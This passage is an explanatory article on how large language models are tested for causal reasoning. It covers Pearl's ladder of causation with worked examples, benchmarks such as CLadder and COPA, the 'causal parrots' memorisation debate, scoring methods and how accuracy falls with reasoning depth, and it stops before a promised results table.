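# Testing causal reasoning in large language models: how accuracy changes with reasoning depth and wording

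## What causal reasoning is and how a language model is tested on it

Causal reasoning means working out what effects something will have or what caused it. For example, a patient uses it when she wonders whether new pills cured her cold or it would have passed anyway. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word, and their answers about causes often sound right. To test whether the models reach those answers by reasoning, researchers give them questions with known answers and count the correct replies. Researchers can learn little from a single score, so they also vary the wording of the questions and the number of steps needed to answer them, and measure how accuracy changes.

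### A late bus and three kinds of question

Suppose it rains on 30% of working days in Ana's town. Ana takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it doesn't. Rain can also slow her bus, and a slow bus makes her late for work. A *causal graph* is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. In this example, arrows run from rain to umbrella, from rain to bus, and from bus to lateness, and none run from the umbrella to anything else.

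A *structural causal model* adds to the graph the rule and chance factors that determine each variable's value. Suppose the chance factor for the bus is traffic, which is light on 20% of days, normal on 60% and heavy on 20%, regardless of the weather. The bus always runs late in heavy traffic and never in light traffic. In normal traffic, it runs late if it rains and on time otherwise. Ana is late exactly when the bus is. We can use this model to compute the answer to any causal question about her mornings.

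The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions onto the three rungs of a *ladder of causation*. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) describes the rungs as seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing means observing which things occur together. When Ana carries an umbrella, it is raining, so either normal or heavy traffic is enough to make her late, and P(late | umbrella) is 80%. Without the umbrella, the probability is 20%. Someone who had only these figures might suspect that carrying an umbrella makes her late.

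Doing concerns *interventions*, such as a policy under which somebody hands Ana an umbrella every morning, written do(umbrella = yes). Setting a variable from outside cuts the arrows that normally determine it, so the umbrella no longer carries information about the weather. Ana's chance of being late is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%, and it is also 38% if somebody confiscates the umbrella every morning. The *average treatment effect* is the change in the probability of an outcome when an intervention switches the cause on rather than off. Here it is zero, although the records showed a difference of 60 percentage points.

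Imagining concerns what would have happened otherwise. Suppose it rained this morning and Ana was late. Would she have been late had it stayed dry? Her lateness rules out light traffic, which leaves normal and heavy traffic at odds of 60 to 20. The next step is to set rain to "no" and run the causal model again with those odds. Only heavy traffic would still have made her late, so the answer is 25%, compared with 20% for a dry day picked at random. This calculation needs the rule for the bus as well as the arrows and recorded frequencies, which were enough for the umbrella question.

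### Knowing a cause and working out an effect

Causal reasoning is different from causal knowledge, such as knowing that smoking causes lung cancer. Someone who calculates 38% from Ana's graph and numbers is reasoning, and would get the same answer if the variables were named X1 to X4.

Language models have a great deal of causal knowledge. Constantinou, Kitson and Zanga (2024), in *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning*, gave GPT-4 Turbo only the variables' labels and had it draw the causal graph. Questionnaire participants judged its graphs the most accurate of those they compared, slightly ahead of graphs by domain experts. The prompt contained no data, so the task tested what the model knew rather than its ability to calculate. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction between "level-1" reasoning, which retrieves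 causal knowledge from the model's parameters and the context, and "level-2" reasoning, which can deduce new causal knowledge.

The best-known commonsense tests measure causal reasoning and background knowledge together. COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, consists of 1,000 questions, each with a premise and two alternatives. In an example from Gordon, in *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, someone tips a bottle, and the solver must choose whether the liquid inside froze or poured out. *SemEval 2012 Task 7* (2012) points out that the premise of a COPA question entails neither alternative, so the solver must supply the missing fact. *Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning* (2021) makes the same point with an item about ripe bananas, which a solver can't answer without knowing that ripening makes them edible.

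*e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) uses much the same format but adds an explanation to each question. It has 21,324 questions, on which people score 92%. In one, Tom holds a copper block and heats it over a fire. Either his fingers feel burnt or the block stays the same, and the explanation is that copper conducts heat well. To reduce giveaways in the wording, Du and colleagues replaced the easy wrong options. Language models that then saw the two options without the premise scored only 54% to 56%. This filter removes clues from the options, but a model that has read many times about hot metal and burnt fingers can still pick the right one from memory. Du and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a model must understand the causal relation to do well.

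CRASS tests the third rung, counterfactuals, at least in form. In one item, reproduced by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *CausalEval*, somebody opens a treasure chest, and the solver chooses among four accounts of what would have happened if they had not. The correct answer is that the chest would have stayed closed. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) sets out the causal graph behind this item, which includes having a key, being physically able to open the chest and releasing the lock. A reader fills in these details without noticing, and then needs hardly any inference to answer. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, report that advanced models already do very well on CRASS, and warn that its items typically negate only one premise.

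Yang and colleagues reviewed 39 data sets and tasks and concluded that a model could probably solve many of them by retrieving domain knowledge. They regard such knowledge as necessary for causal reasoning but not sufficient.

### How researchers put the questions

A *zero-shot* prompt contains the question and perhaps some instructions, while a *few-shot* prompt also includes a few solved examples before the question. Neither changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Performing a task from the prompt alone is called *in-context learning*. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the task.

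A model can answer at once, or it can first produce *written steps*, which most papers call chain of thought. *Reasoning models* such as OpenAI's GPT-5 are specially trained to produce long written steps before they answer. Encoder models and decoder-only models both recur in this literature. An encoder model such as BERT processes the whole input at once, so its representation of each word can draw on all the others, and it usually outputs a classification. A decoder-only model, the design behind most current chatbots, works from left to right and produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending only on what came before.

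Every score should be reported with the *chance level*, the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% with two equally likely options and 25% with four. A model can score well on one causal reasoning test and close to chance on another. Yu and colleagues report that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024, scored 91.2% on COPA when it answered directly and 96.0% with written steps. On CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions that state a causal graph and the relevant numbers, it scored 56.8% and 56.0%, slightly above chance. Some of the gap between the two tests is probably due to arithmetic, which small models often get wrong.

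### The dispute over "causal parrots"

Pearl once dismissed large models as "castles in the air". In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) addressed why models nonetheless answer some causal questions correctly. They start from a theorem that observations without causal assumptions cannot, in general, determine what an intervention would do. Ana's employer, who has only records of umbrellas and lateness, therefore cannot tell how changing one would affect the other. A model that has only seen text seems even less able to work out the effects of an intervention.

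Text contains sentences like "temperature falls with altitude", which report causal conclusions that people reached by taking measurements. A model that learns which words go together also learns these statements, and repeats them when asked a relevant question. Zečević and colleagues call this "correlation of causal facts". They conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it is because the fact was in its training data and repeating it minimised the training error. They say they cannot prove this, because a proof would have to identify what generated the causal statements in the training text and show that repeating them was the best response in training. They consider both steps infeasible or close to it.

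Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) examined models of the same period and were far more optimistic, interpreting the scores as evidence of a real and useful ability. According to *GPTEval* (2023), a survey, they found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 largely outperformed other language models and the best earlier methods at causal discovery (finding which variables influence which) and at counterfactual questions. Zečević and colleagues replied that these results fit their conjecture. One of the data sets, the Tübingen pairs, includes altitude and temperature, and a model can answer that pair with knowledge from an encyclopedia. Yang and colleagues add that Kıcıman's own experiments showed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised all or much of that data set. Both sides therefore accept that memorisation happens, but how much ability remains once it is discounted is still an open question. Zhang, Bauer and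 colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, took a middle position, arguing that models of that time could answer from existing causal knowledge as a panel of domain experts would, but could not yet satisfactorily discover anything new.

Researchers can help distinguish recitation from reasoning by changing the test. If they replace "smoking" and "cancer" with invented words, the accuracy of a model that recites should drop towards chance, while a model that reasons from the stated causal links is unaffected. Lengthening the chain should also make recitation fail quickly, since hardly anybody has written down how the first variable in a chain of ten affects the last. The accuracy of a model that reasons would fall too, but more gradually. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten steps right about 82% of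 the time (0.98 to the tenth power). A decline with depth is therefore weak evidence of recitation by itself, and its steepness matters more.

Zečević and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment with 20 questions of the type "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", using chains of up to ten variables, some of them shuffled or relabelled with random letters. Always answering yes would score 75%, which is a high baseline. GPT-3 scored 45% when given only the question and 100% when also shown worked examples with written steps. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly without examples. An earlier version of the questions was public before GPT-4's training, so its perfect score may be partly due to memorization.

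But the conjecture has a deeper problem, because text contains patterns of inference as well as facts. A model that has learned "if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z" can apply it to words that were not in its training text, and this is not obviously parroting.

Another way to test for recitation is to use new material. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), including Amit Sharma from the Kıcıman paper, gave GPT-4 the name and variables of Asia, a small and widely used benchmark graph, and it reproduced every arrow. A popular method that builds causal graphs with a language model scored 0.93 on Asia, where 1 means it found every arrow and invented none. The same method scored 0.54 on a similarly sized Alzheimer's graph from a recent study. Memory surely explains part of the difference. But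 the five experts who built the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and the final version kept any arrow that two of them supported, so even a good reasoner would miss some.

Chi and colleagues found a similar drop when they tested four models on questions based on news from 2024 instead of COPA and e-CARE. The strongest model, Claude 3 Opus, scored under 70% on the harder version of the news questions. They attribute the drop to the material being new, but the harder version also contains deliberately misleading causal claims, and their comparison cannot separate the two effects.

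*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests six models on open-ended counterfactual questions with long chains of consequences. GPT-5.5 came first and Claude Opus 4.7 second, but all six were far from perfect. The scoring rewards coverage as well as coherent causal structure, so a model can lose marks for omissions as well as for bad reasoning.

### If-then rules as a stand-in

Puzzles built from rules can take ten steps to solve and still have an indisputable answer, which is rare for everyday causal questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, introduced SimpleLogic, a class of such puzzles. Each puzzle has some facts, some rules of the form "if A₁ and A₂ and … then B", and a query that is true if it follows from the facts and rules and false if it doesn't. The letters stand for adjectives from a list of 150, and their meanings don't affect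 the answer.

In an example from *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025), the facts are that Batman is kind and that he is generous. The rules are that anyone kind and generous is helpful, and that anyone helpful is friendly. The question is whether Batman is friendly. Answering it takes two steps: the first rule shows that Batman is helpful, and the second shows that he is therefore friendly. The *reasoning depth* of a question is the smallest number of steps needed to answer it.

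The rules in SimpleLogic are logical implications, so a rule that infers helpfulness from kindness and generosity doesn't claim that they cause it. Roy and colleagues defend using these rules as a substitute for causal problems on the ground that causal reasoning relies on deduction. Following a cause through several intermediate effects requires chaining implications, and an effect with several necessary conditions requires checking that all of them hold. A model that cannot do this with explicit rules is unlikely to do it with a causal graph.

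Not every if-then rule describes a cause. "If Ana has her umbrella, it is raining" is true every day of the year, and a solver can chain it with other rules, but it reverses cause and effect. The rule would fail if someone handed Ana an umbrella on a dry morning, and the if-then format doesn't show which rules would survive such an intervention. Deduction tests therefore cover a skill that causal reasoning needs, but they don't test the difference between observing and intervening.

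These tests have one great advantage in the dispute over whether language models reason or only repeat their training text, because anyone can swap the vocabulary. Roy and colleagues replaced words like "kind" with strings like "a#d}", which no training text has stated facts about. GPT-5 answered every question correctly, zero-shot, in both vocabularies and at depths up to 11. It could not have done this by reciting stored facts, though it may have learned how to follow a rule from text.

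## How questions with known answers are generated

For most causal questions, nobody can look up the right answer. A hospital can record what happened to patients who took a drug, but not what would have happened to the same patients without it. Researchers get around this by making up the situation each question describes. They write down a causal graph and its probabilities, compute the answer, and then put the problem into words. A *question generator* is a program that does this automatically.

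Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, the best-known generator of causal questions, in 2023. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 20 other evaluations that have used its data.

### From a causal graph to a yes-or-no question

CLadder's program picks a causal graph with a few true-or-false variables, probabilities for the graph, and a *query type*, meaning the kind of quantity the question is about. These choices usually determine a number, which the program computes with Pearl's formal methods. The program then fills in a story template with the graph's arrows and probabilities and adds a yes-or-no question, such as whether the number is above zero. For the same number, the correct answer can be yes or no, depending on whether the question is about an increase or a decrease.

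Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, reprint a CLadder story about a couple and an alarm clock. If the husband sets the alarm, his wife sets it only 1% of the time, and if he doesn't, she sets it 61% of the time. The alarm rings with probability 11% if neither sets it, 60% if only she does, 46% if only he does and 92% if both do. The program can ask several questions about these numbers:

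- The average treatment effect compares the chance of ringing when he sets the alarm (46.5%) with the chance when he doesn't (40.9%). Setting it helps by about 6 percentage points.
- The natural direct effect holds the wife's behaviour at what it would be if he had not set the alarm. Measured this way, he raises the chance by 33 points.
- The natural indirect effect changes only the wife's behaviour. It is minus 29 points, because she nearly stops setting the alarm when he does.

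So the answer to "Does husband positively affect alarm clock through wife?" is no, even though he makes the alarm more likely to ring overall. (The direct and indirect effects don't add up to exactly 6 points because each person's action matters slightly less when the other has also acted.)

CLadder has ten query types, which Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, group by rung as follows.

| Rung | Query type | What the question is about |
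|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Marginal probability | How likely Y is overall |
| Seeing | Correlation | Whether Y is more common with X than without it |
| Seeing | Explaining away | Whether one cause becomes less likely once we know that a shared effect and the other cause are present |
| Doing | Average treatment effect | Whether bringing about X makes Y more likely |
| Doing | Back-door adjustment | Whether to compare all cases together or group by group to find X's effect |
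| Doing | Collider bias | Whether X affects Y, given a correlation among cases selected for a shared effect |
| Imagining | Deterministic counterfactual | Whether Y would have happened had X been different, when fixed rules set each variable |
| Imagining | Effect of treatment on the treated | Whether those who had X would have fared differently without it |
| Imagining | Natural direct effect | X's effect on Y apart from an intermediate variable |
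| Imagining | Natural indirect effect | X's effect on Y through an intermediate variable |

Clarke and colleagues instead put collider bias on the first rung, and put both explaining away and the effect on the treated on the second. The grouping in the table fits Pearl's definitions better, since explaining away involves no intervention, and the effect on the treated concerns what would have happened to people who received the treatment if they had not. Accuracy by rung is directly comparable across papers only when they use the same grouping.

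Collider bias is probably the least familiar of the ten. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025) gives an example in which talent and effort both influence admission to elite institutions, and the correlation between them among admitted students is −0.66. The question is whether talent affects effort in this group, and the answer is no because the graph has no arrow between them. Students who got in without much talent probably worked hard, so selecting for admission creates the correlation.

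### When observing and intervening give opposite answers

In an example in CLadder's style, the severity of an illness (Z) influences whether a patient receives a drug (X), and severity and the drug both influence whether the patient stays in hospital for more than a week (Y). Half of the patients are severely ill. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 80% of patients without the drug and 70% of those with it stay more than a week. Among mild cases, the figures are 30% and 20%.

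The answer to the question "Are patients who receive the drug more likely to stay long?" is yes. Of those who receive it, 80% are severe cases, so their chance of a long stay is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. Of those who don't, only 20% are severe cases, so their chance is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. The observed difference is +0.20.

Does giving patients the drug make a long stay more likely? If the hospital gave it to everybody, severity would no longer influence who receives it, and half the recipients would be severe cases. The chance of a long stay would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. If the hospital gave it to nobody, the chance would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. The average treatment effect is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so the answer is no.

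Both calculations average the same four probabilities and differ only in the weights:

P(Y=1 | X=x) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=z) × P(Z=z | X=x)

P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=z) × P(Z=z)

The first line uses the share of severe cases among patients who received treatment x, and the second uses the share among all patients. The drug looks harmful in the records because doctors mostly give it to people who would have stayed long anyway. Severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Rain was also a confounder in the example of Ana's umbrella, but intervening there had no effect, whereas here the effect has the opposite sign from the observed difference.

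The second line is the *back-door adjustment formula*, which works here for two reasons. Giving someone the drug doesn't change how ill they were beforehand, so the weights are P(Z=z). Among equally ill patients, nothing else in this world influences both treatment and outcome, so those who received the drug are comparable with those who did not. That is why CLadder items open by asking the reader to imagine a "self-contained, hypothetical world" with no unmentioned causes. With real patients, a careful reader would want to know about age and other illnesses before answering.

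A back-door path is a route between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions for a valid adjustment set, which may contain several variables. The set must exclude X, Y and anything that X influences, and it must block every connection between X and Y that remains once we delete the arrows leaving X. The formula also requires each group to contain both treated and untreated cases, so that the two can be compared.

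One of CLadder's query types is about this choice. In an item that Vamosi reprints, demand influences both supply and price, supply influences price, and demand is "unobserved". The question is whether looking at the overall correlation is a more correct way to find the effect of supply on price than looking at the correlation case by case according to demand. The answer is no by the back-door criterion, because demand is a confounder. Vamosi put the question to two reasoning models from 2025. Qwen3-32B, prompted for a step-by-step analysis, answered no. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, asked to scrutinise that solution, answered yes on the ground that nobody can sort cases by a variable they haven't observed. It changed its answer after Qwen3 replied. Its objection was still reasonable, which shows that a formally computed answer can depend on how one reads the template.

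### Three vocabularies and the first results

CLadder comes in three versions. The commonsense version uses stories from the literature on causality. The anti-commonsense version replaces a variable with something unrelated, so a question may state that ear shape affects tar deposits in the lungs. In the nonsense version, all the variables are invented words, as in "zory affects gwet". The program computes the answers the same way for all three, so a model that relies on memorized facts should do worse on the last two.

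Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 10,112 questions in 2023 and found similar accuracy on commonsense, anti-commonsense and nonsense questions. With a plain prompt, it scored 62.3%, 60.5% and 63.1% respectively, figures that Vamosi repeats. Guessing would score 50%. These similar scores are only weak evidence that GPT-4 was reasoning, since a model that scores just over 60% can't drop far before it does no better than guessing.

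Jin and colleagues also wrote a prompt called CausalCoT, which asks the model to write out its analysis in steps. The model must extract the causal graph, name the query type, write the query in formal notation, list the probabilities given in the question, derive a formula that uses only those probabilities, calculate the result, and then answer yes or no.

| GPT-4 in 2023 | Overall | Seeing | Doing | Imagining |
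|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 62.0% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 60.6% |
| CausalCoT | 70.4% | 83.4% | 67.5% | 62.1% |

About three quarters of the overall gain came from the first rung, likely because questions about observed frequencies mostly need careful bookkeeping, which the prompt enforces. For an intervention or a counterfactual, the model must also find the right formula, and CausalCoT includes an instruction to derive one but no method for doing so.

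These results are now out of date. Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and gave them to GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026. It scored 81.4% when it answered directly and 94.7% with reasoning switched on. With reasoning, it also scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on each of four test sets from the original release, two of which depart from common sense. In a test by Yu and colleagues, three trained graduate students scored 94.8% on 100 random CLadder questions. Clarke and colleagues doubt that the newer models reach these scores by reasoning, because the generator's output contains patterns that give away answers.

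On the new questions, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 71.0%, nine points above GPT-4's original score with a plain prompt. The model version, the prompt and the mix of query types could each have contributed to the difference, and together they changed the score about as much as CausalCoT had.

### What the tester controls and what comes along unchosen

The main advantage of a generator is that researchers can change one thing at a time. They can keep the graph and numbers but change the story, or keep the story but change the query type, as in the alarm-clock example. They can also change a single probability and recompute the answer.

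The choice of numbers affects whether a solver has to adjust for severity. In the hospital item, the drug lowers the chance of a long stay by ten points among both severe and mild cases, so a solver who compares only the two figures for severe cases will get the sign right without any adjustment. If the drug instead raised the chance by 20 points among mild cases, the overall effect would be +5 points if half the patients were severe cases, but −4 points if 80% were. The solver would then have to weight the effect in each group by its share of patients.

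Xu and colleagues make such changes automatically. They represent a question as a short computer program, change the program, run it to get the new answer, and translate the change back into English. In one variant of the alarm-clock question, they suppose that the alarm rings with probability 46%, not 60%, when only the wife sets it. The effect through the wife shrinks from −29 to −21 points, so the correct answer is still no. A model that overlooked the added sentence would still be right, so testers need changes that reverse the answer to find out whether a model has used a new fact.

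A generator also introduces patterns that nobody chose for the test. CLadder's templates repeat the same phrases across thousands of questions and present the numbers in a regular order. For example, many questions about the average treatment effect give the outcome's probability without the cause and then with it. Sampling the graph and the numbers at random also doesn't ensure that yes and no are equally common within every kind of question. When a collider-bias question asks whether X affects Y, the correct answer is always no. The program that generates SimpleLogic's puzzles about if-then rules may introduce similar patterns.

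Newer generators rely less on templates. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) has a language model write a structural causal model as a Python program, one variable at a time, and then runs the program to get the answers. Another step translates the program into ordinary language. This method allows larger and more varied causal systems, but the computed answer is correct for the text only if the text and the program describe the same system.

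Such translation is hard for small models. Astorga and colleagues asked the 2024 model Qwen-2.5-7B to turn a clinical scale for stroke severity into a program. It succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts when it worked one variable at a time, and in 20 when it wrote the whole program at once. To check translations from program to text, they convert the text back into code and compare the two programs. This should catch many errors, though it could miss an ambiguous sentence if the model interprets it the same way in both directions.

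### Scoring a word, a number or a formula

The simplest score is the percentage of yes-or-no questions answered correctly. On 10,112 questions, the standard error of a score from random guessing is about half a percentage point, so GPT-4's 62% was well above chance. On 100 questions, the standard error is five points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

A model can score near 50% overall without guessing. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, scored 52.1% zero-shot on Clarke and colleagues' questions, but 87.6% on those about average treatment effects and 15.4% on those about explaining away. Guessing would give about 50% on both types, so the model was making a systematic mistake on the second. Accuracy also depends on the balance of yes and no answers. Yu and Zhou found that Qwen2.5-7B answered no to every interventional question in a nonsense-word sample, so its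 accuracy on those questions was the share whose correct answer was no.

Replies without a clear answer can also distort the result. Yu and Zhou tried a CausalCoT prompt on five open models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. Average accuracy on interventional questions in their original wording was 30.9%, which they describe as well below chance. However, about 48% of the replies contained no readable yes or no and counted as wrong. Among the readable replies, accuracy was roughly 60%, close to the 62.6% the same models scored when answering directly. Most of the drop therefore came from replies that did not end in the required form.

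A correct yes or no can also come from the wrong calculation. A model that mistakes correlation for causation gets the hospital question wrong because the observed difference and the effect of intervening have opposite signs. If the signs had agreed, the same mistake would have produced the right answer. One remedy is to ask for more than a yes or no. Astorga and colleagues, for example, have the model give the value of every variable in the system when it predicts the result of an intervention. With ten yes-or-no variables, random guessing would get all of them right about once in a thousand tries.

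Another remedy is to score the stages of an analysis separately. Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) do this in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, which has 174 questions about real data sets, mostly from published research. A system must specify how it would identify the causal effect, including the treatment, outcome and control variables, and must also estimate the effect. A model they describe as state of the art chose the right general strategy in 81% of cases but got the whole specification right in only 38%. A single score for the final estimate would not have separated these specification errors from mistakes in calculation.

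Checking a formula is harder than checking a word, because one quantity can have many correct expressions. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, built a checker called DoVerifier to deal with this. It relies on Pearl's *do-calculus*, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. Under conditions that one can read off the causal graph, the rules permit:

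1. adding or removing an irrelevant observation;
2. exchanging an intervention for an observation;
3. adding or removing an intervention that has no effect.

In the hospital example, the second rule lets us replace do(X=x) with X=x among equally ill patients, but not among all patients, where severity still connects the drug with the length of stay. The third rule gives P(Z=z | do(X=x)) = P(Z=z), since the drug doesn't affect prior severity. Together, these two steps give the adjustment formula.

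DoVerifier applies every permitted rule to the model's expression, then does the same to each new result, and accepts the answer if it reaches the reference expression within a set number of steps. He and colleagues tested it on CLadder with four small open models, which were given two worked examples and wrote out their reasoning. For Mistral-7B, exact matching accepted 58% of the expressions and DoVerifier accepted 94%. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which already mostly used the reference format, the figures were 88% and 90%.

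He and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether the expressions were equivalent. It accepted only 66% of the Llama model's answers, although 88% exactly matched the reference, so at least 22% of the answers were exact matches that GPT-4o rejected. Using a language model to judge formulas is evidently risky, at least with the prompt they used.

DoVerifier lets the checker use a causal graph that the tested model drew. If the model left out the arrow from severity to the drug, the checker could wrongly accept P(Y | X) as the effect of intervening. The expressions, as He and colleagues define them, are also single conditional probabilities, so the search doesn't cover weighted sums like the adjustment formula.

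Checking formulas avoids one problem with numbers. A worked example in He and colleagues' prompt gives 0.17/0.81 − 0.13/0.19 as −0.44, but the printed figures come to −0.47. CLadder most likely computes with exact probabilities and rounds them for the story. Such rounding could make the numbers in a question contradict its official answer when an effect is close to zero.

Some questions have several correct answers, and not only because a formula can be rewritten. If two variables lie on the same back-door path, adjusting for either or both may be valid. Vaidya and colleagues therefore test whether a proposed adjustment set meets the graphical conditions, regardless of the listed answer. They examined 21 valid answers that their checker had selected on the CLEAR benchmark. Eleven differed from the listed answer, so a scorer using only the list would have marked them wrong.

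Their checker also confirms that the model used the right graph and question, chose a valid adjustment set, recorded a permitted operation, reached a number that agrees with an independent calculation, and gave a final answer that follows from that number. Vaidya and colleagues prove that passing these checks guarantees a correct answer about whether an average treatment effect exceeds a threshold. The guarantee holds only if the supplied graph and probabilities are right, the adjustment set contains nothing the treatment influences, and the effect is not too close to the threshold.

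## How reasoning depth is set, and what it does to accuracy

Accuracy usually falls as questions need more steps. How fast it falls depends partly on what researchers count as a step, and on what else they change when they add one. A study from October 2026 reports that most of the leading models it tested score close to chance beyond depth 10. Another, from November, reports that small open models follow chains of 64 steps almost perfectly. Differences in how the studies built their questions explain much of this conflict.

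### What counts as a step

In puzzles built from if-then rules, each application of a rule is a step, so the Batman question has depth 2.

The number of arrows between cause and outcome, the obvious measure of depth in a causal graph, can greatly understate the work involved. In the hospital example, a single arrow leads from the drug to the length of stay, yet the solver has to combine four probabilities and weight them by severity. Counting variables can instead overstate the work. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) grades counterfactual questions by the number of events they mention, from five to nine. In one seven-event example, V4 and V2 together cause V5, V5 causes Y, and the question is whether Y would occur without X and without V4. A solver can ignore most of the graph, because without V4 there is no V5, and without V5 there is no Y.

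In tests based on documents, reasoning depth is the number of hops, meaning facts that the solver must find in different places and combine. "Who founded the company that distributed the film UHF?" takes two hops, one to the company and one to its founder.

Other tests set reasoning depth by the number of updates to a state. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) varies this number from 5 to 50 in three tasks. The solver tracks a 3×3 grid of numbers through rotations and shifts, seven variables whose digits change, or the alliances and rivalries among ten agents. Each update in the last task adds one relationship, and the solver must work out every other relationship that follows from it. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so one update may take many inferences, whereas shifting a row of the grid takes one.

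The number of levels in a proof and the number of rule applications differ most when the proof branches. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) uses puzzles written in Prolog, a programming language built from facts and if-then rules, and defines depth as the number of levels in the proof. Suppose the solver of the Batman puzzle had to infer that he is kind and that he is generous, using a further rule for each, instead of being told. The proof would grow from two levels to three, but from two rule applications to four. In the Prolog puzzles, the median program at depth 10 has 95 rules, all of which the proof needs. At depth 22, the median is about 2,400. Al-Negheimish and her co-authors describe the proofs as simple chains, which fits their four-rule example but not the deeper programs.

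Adding reasoning steps also makes the text longer, and some tests add a distractor with every step. A drop in accuracy can therefore come from the extra steps, the longer text or, in those tests, the distractors.

### When there is no proof

The shortest proof can be measured only for a provable query, because an unprovable one has no proof. Suppose the Batman puzzle leaves out the fact that Batman is generous. To show that "friendly" doesn't follow, the solver must establish that it requires "helpful", that "helpful" requires "generous", and that nothing in the puzzle supplies "generous". For the last step, the solver must check the whole list and rule out every extra rule that could lead to "generous", so the amount of work depends on rules that turn out to be useless.

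Al-Negheimish and colleagues deal with this by pairing the queries. Each program comes with a provable query and an unprovable twin about other objects. The twin's facts are copied from the provable query's, with one change that breaks the proof. Both queries get the same depth label, but the unprovable one typically takes less work because a Prolog interpreter stops at the first failure. At depth 10, the interpreter's median trace has 353 entries for unprovable queries and 686 for provable ones. A solver that happened to check the altered fact first would finish even sooner.

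### What to expect if every step can fail

The earlier calculation for ten steps at 98% generalises to p^N, where p is the probability of getting each step right and N is the number of steps. For 50 steps, p^N is 61% when p = 0.99 and 1.5% when p = 0.92.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s:

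N = ln s / ln p

For s = 50%, this gives about 8 steps at p = 0.92, 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. A model with a 0.1% error rate per step can therefore handle problems about ten times as long as a model with a 1% error rate can, although the two would score almost the same on a one-step test.

On a yes-or-no test, a model can also be right by luck. If half the correct answers are yes and the model guesses whenever it has made an error, its expected accuracy is

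p^N + (1 − p^N)/2 = 1/2 + p^N/2

At 50 steps, the formula gives an accuracy of 80% for p = 0.99 and 51% for p = 0.92. A score of 75% means only half the chains were error-free. The formula also holds for a model that always answers "no" after an error, since it gets every "no" question right and a share p^N of the "yes" questions. Both behaviors give the same overall accuracy, so it helps to report results for "yes" and "no" questions separately.

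Sinha and colleagues state that p^N assumes constant step accuracy, independent errors, and no self-correction. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues instead that most of the risk of error comes from a small share of key tokens, so accuracy depends on how many of those a problem has. It also argues that models routinely revise what they wrote earlier.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy is constant, using a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to English words, then supplied one word per turn and had the models keep a running total. They also edited the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals. Models that answered without written steps were less accurate at turn 100 when the record contained more errors. Even with a fully correct record, they were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start,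 so step accuracy fell as the text grew. Earlier mistakes did not affect reasoning models. GPT-5, from 2025, executed over 2,100 steps in a single turn, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, executed 432. If GPT-5's figure marks the point of 50% success, it corresponds to about one error in 3,000 steps.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more general formula, which multiplies the probabilities of avoiding failure at each step, given no earlier failure. It reduces to p^N when those probabilities are equal. Because p^N already counts a trial as failed at the first error, later errors can't lower the predicted accuracy. Chapra and colleagues call p^N optimistic because an early error corrupts every later step, but that corruption doesn't make the formula optimistic.

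### Checking the formula against data

Chapra and colleagues fitted p^N to the results of five older, non-reasoning models, with 40 trials at each depth. The models wrote out the state after every update. The table compares observed accuracy with p^N for three of the fits.

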